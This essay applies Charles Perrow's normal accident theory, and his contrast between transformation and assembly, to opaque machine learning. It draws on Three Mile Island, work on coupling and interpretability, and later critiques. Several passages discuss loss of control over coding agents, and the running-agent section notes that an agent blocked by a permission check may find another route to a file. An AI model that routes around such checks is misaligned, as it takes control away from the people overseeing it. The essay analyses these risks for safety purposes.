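# Perrow's transformation processes as an analogy for opaque machine learning systems

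## What Perrow meant by a transformation process

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist at Yale University who studied organisations and, from 1979 on, accidents in them. Perrow's best-known book, *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), argues that serious accidents are inevitable in some industries because the parts of their systems affect one another in ways nobody foresees. The main example is nuclear power, and others are chemical plants, aircraft and recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another).

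In the introduction to the book, Perrow makes a distinction that readers have mostly overlooked. Some industries change the nature of their raw material, as a chemical reaction does, which Perrow calls a transformation process. Others do fabrication or assembly, shaping or joining parts that go on behaving much as they did before. In many transformation systems, Perrow writes on page 10 of the 1999 edition, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". Small failures in such systems are especially likely to spread in unexpected ways. Machine learning can be compared to these systems because engineers can train a system without being able to explain what it has learned. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up Perrow's theory, but usually other parts of it.

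Perrow gives the distinction only a few sentences there. A review of *Normal Accidents* written for an Ohio University course adds examples. Chemical reactions and turbulent fluid flow are typical transformations because nobody can watch them happen. Engineers who design such a process by trial and error may produce one that works without fully understanding it. Bridges and large buildings also fail, but builders usually have a better chance of finding out what went wrong and learning from it.

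Perrow's interest in raw material goes back to his 1967 paper, "A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations", which treats technology as the work people do on an object to change it. Beverly Lynch, who used Perrow's framework to study library departments, quotes his definition, in which the object, or raw material, may be "a living being, human or otherwise, a symbol or an inanimate object". Teaching and smelting are therefore both technologies. The paper then sorts technologies by how many exceptional cases the worker meets, and by whether the worker can solve them through analysis or has to rely on experience and guesswork. So Perrow had the idea that people can handle a material competently without understanding it well before he turned to accidents. But the 1967 definition is wide enough to include assembly, such as bolting two plates together, and Perrow only contrasted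 transformation with assembly in the later book.

### Complexity, coupling and two kinds of accident

The theory rests on two other ideas. The first is interactive complexity, the tendency of a system's parts to affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to understand quickly. The opposite is a linear interaction, which is either part of the expected production sequence or easy to see. Perrow's example of an unplanned but visible interaction is a crane losing its grip on a load above a boiler. The crane operator knows exactly what will happen next.

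Complexity is a matter of degree. Perrow insists that most interactions in every system are linear, and that even the most complex plant has only a few complex interactions. A system can also be complex without sophisticated machinery. A university counts as complex, although it has little technology.

The second idea is tight coupling, which means that the system has no slack, so a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled plant, operators cannot delay the process, the steps come in a fixed order, and the only reliable buffers are those the designers planned in advance. A loosely coupled organisation has room to improvise. If a lecturer falls ill, for example, somebody else can take the class.

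A system can have one of the two properties without the other. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia entry, describes a dam as linear but tightly coupled. When part of a dam fails, people understand what is happening but can't stop it. Perrow had not always separated the two properties. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), an article that preceded the book, refers to parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the phrases meant the same thing.

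With these terms Perrow separates two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, something breaks and the damage spreads along a path that designers could have traced beforehand. A system accident is the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (p. 70, quoted in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of the book). Each failure may be trivial and have a backup, but together they cause harm. Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are characteristic of the system, however rarely they happen. He observes that it is also normal for people to die, though each person dies only once.

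System accidents are rare, and most disasters are of the other kind. *Accidents, Normal* discusses the Challenger space shuttle, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and argues that none of them was truly a system accident. In each, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by the entry's count, happened at a chemical plant, and Chernobyl at a nuclear reactor. Transformation industries can therefore have disasters that have nothing to do with mysterious interactions.

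The encyclopedia entry lists eight features that make a system complex, each with a linear opposite. The last column of the table below adds an explanation of each.

| Complex systems | Linear systems | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Unrelated equipment stands close together, so a leak or fire can cross over |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One part serves several others, and they all fail with it |
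| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Trouble in one unit travels to the next |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Only one material, part or person will do |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A later step alters an earlier one |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Adjusting one setting shifts another |
| Indirect information | Direct information | Operators infer the state of the process from instruments |
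| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Nobody knows fully how the process works |

Limited understanding is the last of the eight features. In the book's longer table, a note associates it with transformation processes, and a matching note associates extensive understanding with fabrication and assembly. The table doesn't mention the distinction anywhere else. The other features concern layout, wiring, supplies and controls, and a system could have most of them even if its engineers fully understood every process in it.

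### Three Mile Island

The accident that prompted the theory shows how much can depend on indirect information. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, perhaps a cupful of water leaked from a seal and set off a false signal. The signal stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system, which carries heat away from the water around the reactor core. Emergency pumps started, but valves that somebody had closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but the light registered only that the signal to close had been sent. According to the Ohio University review, all of this happened within the first thirteen seconds.

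Over the next 140 minutes, about a third of the coolant escaped through the open valve. The operators did not know this because they had no direct way to read the water level in the core. They could read the level in the pressurizer, a surge tank connected to the cooling system, and it was rising. They had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, since without a cushion of steam at the top a shock wave could burst the pipes. So they cut back the emergency water that was keeping the core covered, and more than half of the core melted.

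An official of Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, was reluctant to recommend a gauge in the core as a remedy because it would make other problems worse. Perrow treats such trade-offs as typical of complex systems.

### How transformation is supposed to breed complexity

Readers can piece together the link between transformation and complexity from the book and the cases, but Perrow never sets it out as a single argument.

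Transformation processes are hard to observe directly. A reaction takes place inside a closed vessel, often at a temperature and pressure that would destroy a camera or kill a person, so operators read a few quantities at the edges and infer the rest. On an assembly line, operators can mostly see what is happening.

Engineers learn about a transformation process by finding conditions under which it works and running it there, so their beliefs about it hold across the range they have tried and may fail outside it. Perrow quotes an engineer's account of a chemical plant with a reformer, a furnace in which gas reacts with steam. The plant's start-up procedure assumed that lowering the pressure of the fuel gas would directly change the temperature of the material leaving the reformer. This was false over part of the range, because any fuel beyond what the air supply could burn passed unburned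 into another section of the furnace and left the temperature reading unchanged. An operator watching that reading could easily misjudge how far to turn the pressure down. The plant's staff learned this from a catastrophic failure. When the engineer presented the paper, an audience member said of such plants, "I don't think anybody is sophisticated enough to operate the plant safely."

A changing material can also turn into something the designers never planned for. At Three Mile Island, the overheated zirconium casing of the fuel rods reacted with water and gave off hydrogen. Thirty-three hours into the accident, the hydrogen exploded, producing half the pressure the building was designed to withstand. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the designers had not conceived of this reaction, and an adviser to the official overseeing the recovery heard that it would not happen. Parts on an assembly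 line do not turn into something else, even when a misplaced bolt jams a machine.

Engineers also add connections on purpose. Because heat costs money, a chemical plant uses waste heat from reactions at one stage to warm an earlier or later one. A fault can travel along any of these links, sometimes backwards. Finally, the reaction continues while people work out what to do. In a nuclear reactor, the problem outlasts even a successful shutdown, because fission products keep decaying and releasing heat for days. According to the Ohio University review, this is the main limit on how safe any redesign could be.

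Together, these features let a small fault spread far while the operators act on a mistaken understanding of it. They depend on transformation to different degrees. Poor visibility, patchy knowledge and unexpected by-products come from the chemistry or physics. The heat loops are there to save money, and a less efficient plant could do without many of them. Speed is an aspect of coupling, which would be dangerous even in a process that everyone understood.

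### Bread, drugs and aircraft

Perrow's chart is a good test of the link between transformation and complexity. It places 23 kinds of activity on a grid, with interactions running from linear to complex on one axis and coupling from loose to tight on the other. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and recombinant DNA are all in the tight and complex corner, so in these cases transformation and complexity go together.

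Yet the linear half of the chart includes "some continuous processing", with drugs and bread as the examples. Both are transformations. Baking changes dough permanently, and bakers made bread reliably for thousands of years before anyone could explain yeast. Perrow writes that making pharmaceuticals is "anything but simple, though it is linear" (p. 78). So transformation is not enough to make a system complex in his sense, and the bakers' example suggests that ignorance of the mechanism isn't either.

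Bread making may produce so few surprises partly because of experience. Perrow supposes that many production processes began as complex and tightly coupled, and that better designs and procedures then removed the surprises. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review of the book, Steven Kelman asks how far continued experience with nuclear power or genetic engineering would do the same. The chart cannot answer this question because it shows only where things stood in 1984.

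Aircraft also weaken the link between transformation and complexity, because flying one is complex but is not mainly a transformation process. Perrow lists the production of F-16 fighters, which is assembly, as linear, next to pharmaceuticals, but the chart places aircraft themselves among the complex systems. An aircraft does contain a transformation, since its engines burn fuel. But *Accidents, Normal* describes the jet engine as less complex and more linear than the piston engine, and since both burn fuel, the presence of a transformation cannot explain the difference.

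The book illustrates the same point with a shipping accident. The tanker Dauntless Colocotronis was travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it scraped over a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where a tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed, thinned and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated until a spark ignited it. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. The trouble arose because two otherwise unrelated compartments shared a wall, not because anyone poorly understood how oil burns.

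Transformation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for interactive complexity. At most, it makes such complexity more likely by increasing the chance of limited understanding and indirect information. Perrow's qualifiers "many", "generally" and "sometimes" fit this weaker reading. The chart contradicts the stronger claim that any process which works for unknown reasons is bound to produce system accidents.

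### Recombinant DNA

Perrow treated genetic engineering somewhat separately from the rest. In 1984 the industry was so new that it had hardly any accident record, so Perrow had to argue from what might happen. The possibility that worried Perrow most was what the book calls an eco-system accident, in which systems that people thought were independent interact because they share a natural environment. The book's example is Lake Peigneur in Louisiana. The drillers and miners there each understood their own work well enough, but in 1980 a crew drilling for oil under the lake broke into a salt mine, and the lake drained into it.

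With recombinant DNA, the link between the systems would be a living thing. Scientists alter a bacterium, and it works as intended in the tank. In soil, a river or somebody's gut, it meets conditions and other organisms that no one has tested it with, and it may behave in ways no one saw in the laboratory. It can also multiply. At Three Mile Island, the unexpected reactions took place inside the plant and the building largely contained them, whereas an altered bacterium could cause trouble after it leaves the plant, even if production went perfectly.

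Perrow did not claim to know how likely that was. In a passage quoted in the *Columbia Journal* review, he names technologies that could be catastrophic for bystanders and future generations. He includes nuclear power and nuclear weapons without qualification, but recombinant DNA only "arguably".

### Three verdicts

In the last chapter, Perrow makes a different policy recommendation for each of the three transformation industries. He argues that society should abandon nuclear power, along with nuclear weapons. It should restrict DNA research and production, where the benefits look large enough to justify some risk, though less than people were then taking. It should tolerate and improve chemical plants, which are self-correcting to some degree and could be made safer still with modest effort.

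The main reason for the difference is how many people an accident could kill, and who they are. Perrow counted passengers and bystanders but not operators. By that count, the worst accident with a reactor or an engineered organism could be "very, very large indeed", while one at a chemical plant would normally kill hundreds. Alternatives also mattered. Perrow thought solar power and safer coal plants could replace reactors, though he accepted that closing the reactors would cause serious economic disruption. He also considered the objection that strict rules on genetic engineering in the United States would hand the market to Japan, and replied that the public would get the same benefits from a Japanese firm as from an American one. The *Columbia Journal*'s reviewer found the economics "vague and superficial", which seems right, at least for the quoted passages.

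The verdicts do not follow from transformation, since all three industries involve it. Applying Perrow's policy conclusions to another technology therefore requires a separate argument about how much harm that technology could do and what could replace it.

### Neural networks in brief

By 2001 Perrow was listing software failures among the newer sources of risk. A neural network is unusual software because nobody writes down the rules it follows. It is a very long calculation that uses numbers called weights, of which a large model has many billions, to turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights start random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts all of them a little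 in the better direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, adjusting the same weights in a shorter round of training on selected examples or on scores for good and bad answers, to make it more useful or better behaved. Deployment means putting the finished model to work for users, usually with its weights fixed. The engineers know the training procedure exactly, since they wrote it, and they can read every weight it produced. But they mostly cannot explain from those numbers why the model gives one answer and not another, or predict what it will do with an input unlike any they have tried. This is called opacity, and research that tries to reduce it by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings is called interpretability.

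## The case that trained models resemble reactors and chemical plants

Writers who apply Perrow to AI mostly treat opacity as one reason AI systems count as complex. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes the broadest claim in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), arguing that AI systems meet all of Perrow's relevant criteria and that many of these systems may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

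### Black boxes and missed warnings

According to Maas, operators can only infer how neural networks work. Nobody can formally prove how the networks will behave, their output may be partly random, and no simulation covers every situation in which they will be used. After a failure, operators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data, a malicious input or a virus. Maas lists this difficulty under common-mode failure, though it is closer to what Perrow called indirect information.

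Opacity also hides near misses. In a chemical plant, a valve that sticks without hurting anyone is a warning engineers can act on. Maas points out that with some AI systems, it is unclear what a near miss would look like. Suppose a model that reads X-rays reaches the right diagnosis only because it has picked up on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. Its record will show a correct answer. Operators may therefore get few warnings, and they may learn little from a good record about how bad an eventual failure could be. Perrow suggests that experience removed the surprises from many production processes, but experience can only do that if people notice what nearly went wrong.

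Maas adds that AI systems can act faster than a reactor, sometimes too fast for a person to step in. Safeguards such as an automatic shutdown or a program that monitors the model may not help, because each is one more part that can fail unnoticed, and people who trust it may take more risks.

Maas also allows exceptions. An algorithm that advises judges on sentencing may be biased, but courts act slowly, so people have time to check its output. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share lessons. Both protections disappear in a contest, above all a military one, where each side gains by acting first. So the argument is strongest for opaque systems that also act quickly and do things people cannot undo.

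### From checkpoints to a single network

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, give the example that comes closest to Perrow's contrast between transformation and assembly. Early machine translation programs worked in separate steps. One labelled each word's part of speech, another replaced the words with their equivalents in the other language, and another added the right grammatical endings. Each step needed its own checks, which could catch an error before it reached the next step. A modern system does the whole job in one neural network, without those checkpoints.

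Suppose a program translates "the bank was steep" as a sentence about a financial institution. With an older program made of separate steps, an engineer could look at the dictionary step, see that it had picked the wrong sense of "bank", and add a rule. With a single neural network, the engineer can collect more sentences about river banks, train the network on them, and check whether the mistake goes away and whether anything else has changed. Engineers develop chemical processes through much the same trial and error.

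Bianchi and colleagues use the example to illustrate complexity and do not connect it with transformation. The single network has fewer named parts than the older program, but more internal interactions that nobody can inspect. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

They also add two features to Perrow's scheme, availability and incompleteness. Few people can get hold of a reactor, but anyone can download many AI models, so failures can start in many places. A model is incomplete in that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and only on data similar to its training data. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time, and answer that it might depend on what happened the rest of the time.

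They draw their point about incompleteness from Chan's *Loss of Control*, a 2021 workshop paper that also applies normal accident theory to AI. According to Chan, a model may perform badly on data unlike anything in its training, which can cause unwanted results once people use it. Perrow's reformer had a similar problem, because its start-up procedure relied on a rule that held over only part of the range.

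### What operators can see

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) turn Perrow's ideas into a checklist for rating an AI system before it fails. One item is observability, rated from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings anyone could easily follow. They combine this with how long the system's outputs take to have an effect, how closely people watch it, and how easily they could correct it. On an assembly line, they note, a few seconds pass between steps, and an operator can see when something goes wrong. In a nuclear plant or automated share trading, operators may not have enough time to intervene or be able to see the problem. This comparison is close to Perrow's, but it concerns how quickly people can intervene rather than what happens to the material.

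The checklist also covers the "knowledge gap", the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. It combines this gap with the amount of energy in the system to estimate how much damage an accident could do, and to whom. At every energy level, moving from a medium to a high knowledge gap raises the damage by one grade and extends the possible victims to future generations. These grades are judgements adapted from earlier work on accident theory, and are not based on accident data. But they treat using something without understanding it as a separate risk, which Perrow's chart does not do. A robot vacuum cleaner gets a low rating for the gap because its makers designed the software from well-understood principles.

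The best industrial example for this case is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers had trouble with adaptive controllers, devices that learn from a plant's data and adjust their own settings while running it. Some kept a plant steady for a long time, then made it oscillate before steadying it again. While the plant was steady, its signals carried too little information for the controller to find the right settings, so the settings drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller corrected itself. Designers could not predict this fault because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant, although engineers later understood it and found ways to reduce it.

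Better instruments can also mislead. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy worry that a program that explains an AI system's failures could do the same. They describe a simulated household robot that explains its failures in plain words. Its explanations are reliable about 90% of the time and help inexperienced users fix the problems. But Williams and Yampolskiy think a system that reports only that it has broken down is easier to fix than one that gives a false reason.

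The papers by Maas, by Bianchi and colleagues, and by Williams and Yampolskiy all apply Perrow's theory to AI, but none compares training to a transformation process. The first two do not apply Perrow's word "transformation" to machine learning. Williams and Yampolskiy write that most AI of the time lacked any will to do more than "transform inputs into outputs", but they are grading how independently a system acts and do not link the phrase to Perrow's industries.

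### Grown, crafted or brewed

Other writers have made essentially that comparison without relying on Perrow. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but does not determine the plant's exact shape. Similarly, engineers choose the network's general design, the data and the training method, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these. Amodei also compares models to a bacterial colony, which is closer still to Perrow's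 recombinant DNA.

Amodei concludes that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. They also struggle to prove that the danger is real, which makes it harder to win support for precautions, a point similar to Maas's about near misses. Perrow's chemical plants and the bakers' example count against Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". They involve the same kind of gap in understanding, though it may be wider for AI.

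Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, makes the gardening comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). People can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, he says, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the same idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building AI more capable than people. The second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book website's *Resources for Chapter 2* argues that modern AI breaks many assumptions people make about human inventions. Another chapter, according to the website's *Resources for Chapter 11*, is called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". It covers how AI companies plan to make a superhuman system share human aims, so "alchemy" refers to safety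 methods in particular.

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, had already called machine learning alchemy in a 2017 conference talk, complaining that its practitioners relied on methods whose success they could not explain. The word fits Perrow's distinction because alchemists heated, dissolved and mixed materials, and some of their recipes worked long before anyone had a theory of chemistry.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has disputed that models are opaque, telling the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. Researchers who work on understanding models at leading AI companies flatly rejected this, according to the book website's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*

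### The analogy in two versions

In this comparison, "AI" could mean training, which turns data into weights, or running a trained model, which turns inputs into answers or actions. The table compares each process with a reactor or chemical plant.

| | Reactor or chemical plant | Training | Running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Fuel or chemicals | Text, images and people's ratings of answers | Requests, documents and results from other programs |
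| Process | A reaction in a closed vessel | Many small changes to the weights | A calculation that uses the finished weights |
| Product | Heat or new chemicals | A set of weights | Answers and actions |
| Operators | Control-room staff | Engineers who choose the data and settings | Staff and users who give the model tasks and approve its actions |
| Instruments | Gauges and alarms | Error measurements, test scores and interpretability tools | Activity records, monitoring programs and the model's own explanations |
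| What people do not understand | How the reaction behaves outside the tested range | Why this data produced these abilities and habits | Why this input led to this action |

During training, engineers watch the average error fall. This measurement is accurate, but they can learn little from it about how the model reaches its answers, just as the operators at Three Mile Island could learn little about the water in the core from the pressurizer level. Test scores have the same limit, since they cover only the questions that the test writers thought to include.

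Interpretability tools come closer to a gauge inside the vessel. Google DeepMind describes its own as "a microscope", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These tools still give only a partial view. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model, but he suspects that even a small model has a billion or more. Axios also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models "is starting to get really hard".

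A fault in training usually does its damage later and somewhere else. Engineers can pause a training run and go back to a saved copy of the weights, so the process has some slack. But if they overlook a fault, every copy of the finished model will have it. Perrow's closest case is again recombinant DNA, where the main worry was also what happens after production. Training can also have something like the heat loops in a chemical plant. Bianchi and colleagues mention systems that use one model's output as the reward for training another, so the first model's errors can pass to the second.

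A running model has less slack, especially when it works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision. A coding agent reads a file, changes it, runs a test and reads the result before deciding what to do next. Each output becomes part of the next input, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. An agent's raw material is also harder to control than a chemical plant's. A chemical company can specify the purity of what it buys, but an agent that reads web pages takes in whatever strangers have written there.

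In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues put existing AI on the loosely coupled side of Perrow's chart, because few systems connected models to one another, but they expected future AI to be tightly coupled. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines such a case, a coding agent working inside the company that developed it. The paper applies three methods from safety engineering, which looks for dangers in how parts interact as well as in the parts themselves. Its definition of loss of control depends partly on time. People have lost control when they can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm, which is much the same problem a plant operator faces in a runaway reaction.

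Training and running agents support different parts of Perrow's theory. Training is the better example of knowing that a process works without knowing why, while a running agent better illustrates a process that leaves no time to find out. In the strongest version of the analogy, training leaves an unknown tendency in the weights, and the running system then receives an input that triggers it and can act before anyone understands what is happening.

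### Five changes and 26 combinations

Arithmetic shows why testing each change to a model separately may not be enough. Suppose a developer makes five changes between one version of a model and the next:

- adding a large collection of computer code to the training data
- removing low-quality web pages
- rewarding shorter answers
- training the model to warn users about dangerous instructions
- training it on long tasks that use other programs

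Testing each of five changes alone takes five tests. But the developer could include or leave out each change, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible versions. One has no changes, five have a single change, and the other 26 combine two or more. For n changes, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 such combinations, so ten changes give 1,013 and twenty give more than a million. If the developer makes the changes one after another and the order matters, five changes give 320 possible sequences of two or more.

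Suppose the model has learned to put its warnings at the end of an answer. The reward for brevity passes its test because the answers are shorter and still correct, and the training on warnings passes because the warnings appear. Together, the two changes produce a model that shortens its answers by dropping the end, including the warnings, a failure that neither test would have revealed.

To release one model, the developer can test only the version with all five changes, which is the one people will use, instead of all 26 combinations. The number of combinations matters more when that version misbehaves, because the engineers may have to train several more versions to find the pair of changes responsible. The fix is then a sixth change that could interact with the other five.

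The same arithmetic applies to a bridge with five new parts, but a bridge engineer can rule out most combinations beforehand because a railing at one end does not affect a bolt at the other. In a neural network, all five changes adjust the same weights, so engineers have no comparable way of knowing which changes will not affect each other. Training resembles a chemical reaction because of this difference, not because of the number of combinations.

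### Building from tested modules

If the trouble comes from mixing all the functions in one set of weights, developers could instead build a system from modules with narrow jobs, test each module separately, and connect them through links that people can inspect. This would make AI more like an assembly process. A chain of five modules has only four links, and engineers could record what passes along each one. They could also replace a faulty module without retraining the rest, and load a module only for the tasks that need it, so that a system drafting a letter would not have the module for making payments.

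Writers who apply Perrow to AI recommend more modest steps, mostly changes to what surrounds the model. Maas suggests reducing coupling or opacity wherever possible, limiting a system's speed and freedom outside the setting it was meant for, and using varied designs so that one flaw does not make them all fail. Williams and Yampolskiy want a non-AI backup wherever people could neither switch the system off nor easily correct it.

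Dividing a system into modules reduces its performance. Developers of translation systems gave up separate steps because single networks translated better. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar trade-off in image-recognition programs, which get part of their accuracy from patterns that people cannot see. Training these programs to use only more robust patterns makes them less accurate. A company that chose modules might therefore fall behind competitors that did not.

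Dividing a system into modules does not make each module understandable. If the modules are neural networks, engineers can read what passes between them but cannot explain what happens inside each one. Bianchi and colleagues observe that language systems built as chains of models pass errors and biases from one model to the next. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an image-captioning system with three parts: one identifies objects, one writes possible captions, and one ranks them. Its developers added a tool to predict failures, which has to account for how small errors in the separate parts add up, as well as for each part on its own. Modules that share an underlying model could share its flaws, and would then fail together.

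Inspecting the links also takes time. Bianchi and colleagues consider a car with a language model connected to its steering and brakes, and suggest a screen where the driver confirms each operation. A driver has time to confirm a change of route but not an emergency stop.

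## The case that the comparison misleads

The comparison could mislead if trained models differ from reactors and chemical plants in some respect that matters, or if Perrow's theory is a poor guide even to reactors. Critics have published objections to the theory since the 1990s, mostly without AI in mind. Two of the differences are clear from simply comparing the technologies: engineers can read a model's weights and can pause its training.

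### Engineers can read every weight

Nobody can see into the core of a running reactor, but anyone who has a model's weights can read all of them and record its activations, the intermediate numbers the network calculates between input and output. A water gauge in the core would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, whereas engineers studying a model already have every reading and still cannot explain what it does.

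*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) helps separate the two problems by listing what a person or program needs to control a process: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. Readable weights provide observations but no model. Even observing is hard at this scale, since someone who read one of GPT-3's 175 billion weights every second would need about 5,500 years to read them all.

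The operators at Three Mile Island lacked a correct understanding of the plant as well as a gauge, since they drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate pressurizer reading. The start-up procedure for Perrow's reformer was based on a similar misinterpretation of an accurate temperature reading. Perrow's theory therefore already includes people who misunderstand good readings, so the difference from AI is smaller than it looks. The developers of the leading commercial models also keep the weights private, so most users cannot see inside those models at all.

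Access to the weights is still an advantage. Engineers can run a model on the same input repeatedly, change a single activation and see whether the answer changes, but they cannot replay a meltdown. Researchers may therefore find it easier to learn how a model works than how an accident unfolded inside a reactor, and the analogy will become less apt if they do.

### Engineers can pause training

The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* lists six signs of tight coupling, and training shows few of them. When engineers stop a training run, the weights stay as they are, whereas a reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after shutdown.

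| Sign of tight coupling | Training | Running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay is impossible | Engineers can pause for a week | A person can pause it, if anyone notices in time |
| Steps come in a fixed order | Engineers can reorder data and stages | The agent often chooses the order |
| Only one method works | Many designs and data sets will do | The agent can often find another method |
| There is little slack in supplies and staff | Idle computers are expensive | Reviewers may be too few to check every action |
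| Designers must plan the buffers | Saved copies of the weights | Approval steps and limits on access |
| Designers must plan the substitutes | An earlier version | An older model or a trained person, if the company kept one |

So the objection is right about training. It is weaker for a running agent, because restoring old weights does not reverse a payment the agent has made. Restoring them also does not change copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

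The table also shows that Perrow's signs are hard to apply to agents. Perrow counts a choice of methods as slack because it helps people recover. The staff at Three Mile Island kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed to cool a core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days. With an agent, the system that people are trying to control has the choice of methods. If a permission check blocks one route to a file, the agent may find another.

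Coupling also depends on design and management. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Managers can also remove slack. Wolf (2002) suggests in *Normal accident theory validated* that tight coupling in oil refineries may result from budget decisions as well as from the process itself. Similarly, a developer with a launch date to meet may leave a saved copy of the weights unused.

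### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In Perrow's definition, a system accident requires several failures that interact, but a model can do harm even when the computers work, the training program has no bugs and the error falls as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model estimated how ill people were from the cost of their past care. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

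Leveson and colleagues had already made this complaint about Perrow's theory in general. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would affect one another.

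The organisational scholar Scott Snook studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, but Snook found no equipment breakdown or gross negligence that could explain the deaths. Over time, each unit had adapted the rules to suit its own work, and the units' habits no longer fitted together. Snook called this a "normal accident without any failures", and Perrow accepted the idea in the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. With that change, the theory can cover a model that works as designed and still does harm, but it may also cover almost anything that goes wrong in a complicated organisation.

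The sociologist John Downer offers a rival analogy in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the working paper behind the 2011 article *737-Cabriolet*. It describes Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the plane's skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that any tear would open one panel and release the pressure safely. Its engineers checked this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the plane's planned life, and found no major cracks.

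But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha plane was built in 1969 and flew in salty air. Some of its glue had failed, and salt water got between the metal sheets. Tiny cracks around a row of rivets then joined into one too long for the straps to stop. The official investigation criticised the airline's maintenance, but Downer argues that Boeing's beliefs about cracks were reasonable on the evidence it had. He calls the failure an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false.

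The table shows Downer's contrast with system accidents, and its last column applies the same tests to a model that has learned something harmful.

| | System accident | Epistemic accident | Harmful behaviour learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unlucky combination of small failures | A reasonable belief that is false | Often a false belief about what the model has learned |
| Where it is most likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems | New models and new uses |
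| Will it happen again? | Probably not in the same way | Probably | Probably, since every copy has the same weights |
| What engineers learn | Little | A great deal | Less, if nobody can find the mechanism |

On most of these points, the model resembles the fuselage more than Three Mile Island. The last row is less encouraging for AI. After Aloha, investigators could examine the plane, and engineers changed how they inspected others. When a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea in 1954, investigators could not work out why. Another Comet crashed before they recovered the wreckage and found that the square windows had concentrated stress at their corners. Engineers can similarly be unable to work out why an opaque model failed, even when they have all of its weights.

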